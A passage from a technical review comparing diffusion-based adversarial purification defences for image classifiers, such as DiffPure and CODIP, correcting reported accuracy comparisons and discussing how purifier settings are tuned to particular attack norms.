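| DiffPure, ordinary classifier | Full defence, adjoint gradients | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The rows are not comparable because CODIP was tested against attacks that did not account for it, while DiffPure was tested against attacks using gradients that Lee and Kim later found too inaccurate. DiffPure did much worse in later tests by Chen and colleagues, especially under StAdv. Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure's l2 robustness at 0.5 but not at 1.0. CODIP has no published result for StAdv.

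The comparison between CODIP and PAT also needs correcting. Blau and colleagues list PAT's accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.5 as 33.30%. Nie and colleagues list another version of PAT at 34.9% under l2 attacks of size 1.0, so the 33.30% was probably also measured at 1.0. CODIP's best CIFAR-10 result at that size is 66.15%, which would reduce its reported lead from 52 points to about 33. The base classifier alone accounts for 21 of those 33 points.

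Purifiers do not need an attack for training, but their designers still choose settings to suit a particular type of attack. DiffPure's main tests use a different t* for each norm, and NADD stops its correction at 0.585 for l-infinity attacks and 0.434 for l2 attacks. A defender who expects both must choose a compromise setting. However, the DiffPure test in the table above uses one t* throughout, and Blau and colleagues keep CODIP's settings fixed for each classifier across all four threat models. Diffusion purification cannot repair some changes at any setting. Nie and colleagues note that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions that alter an image's colours.
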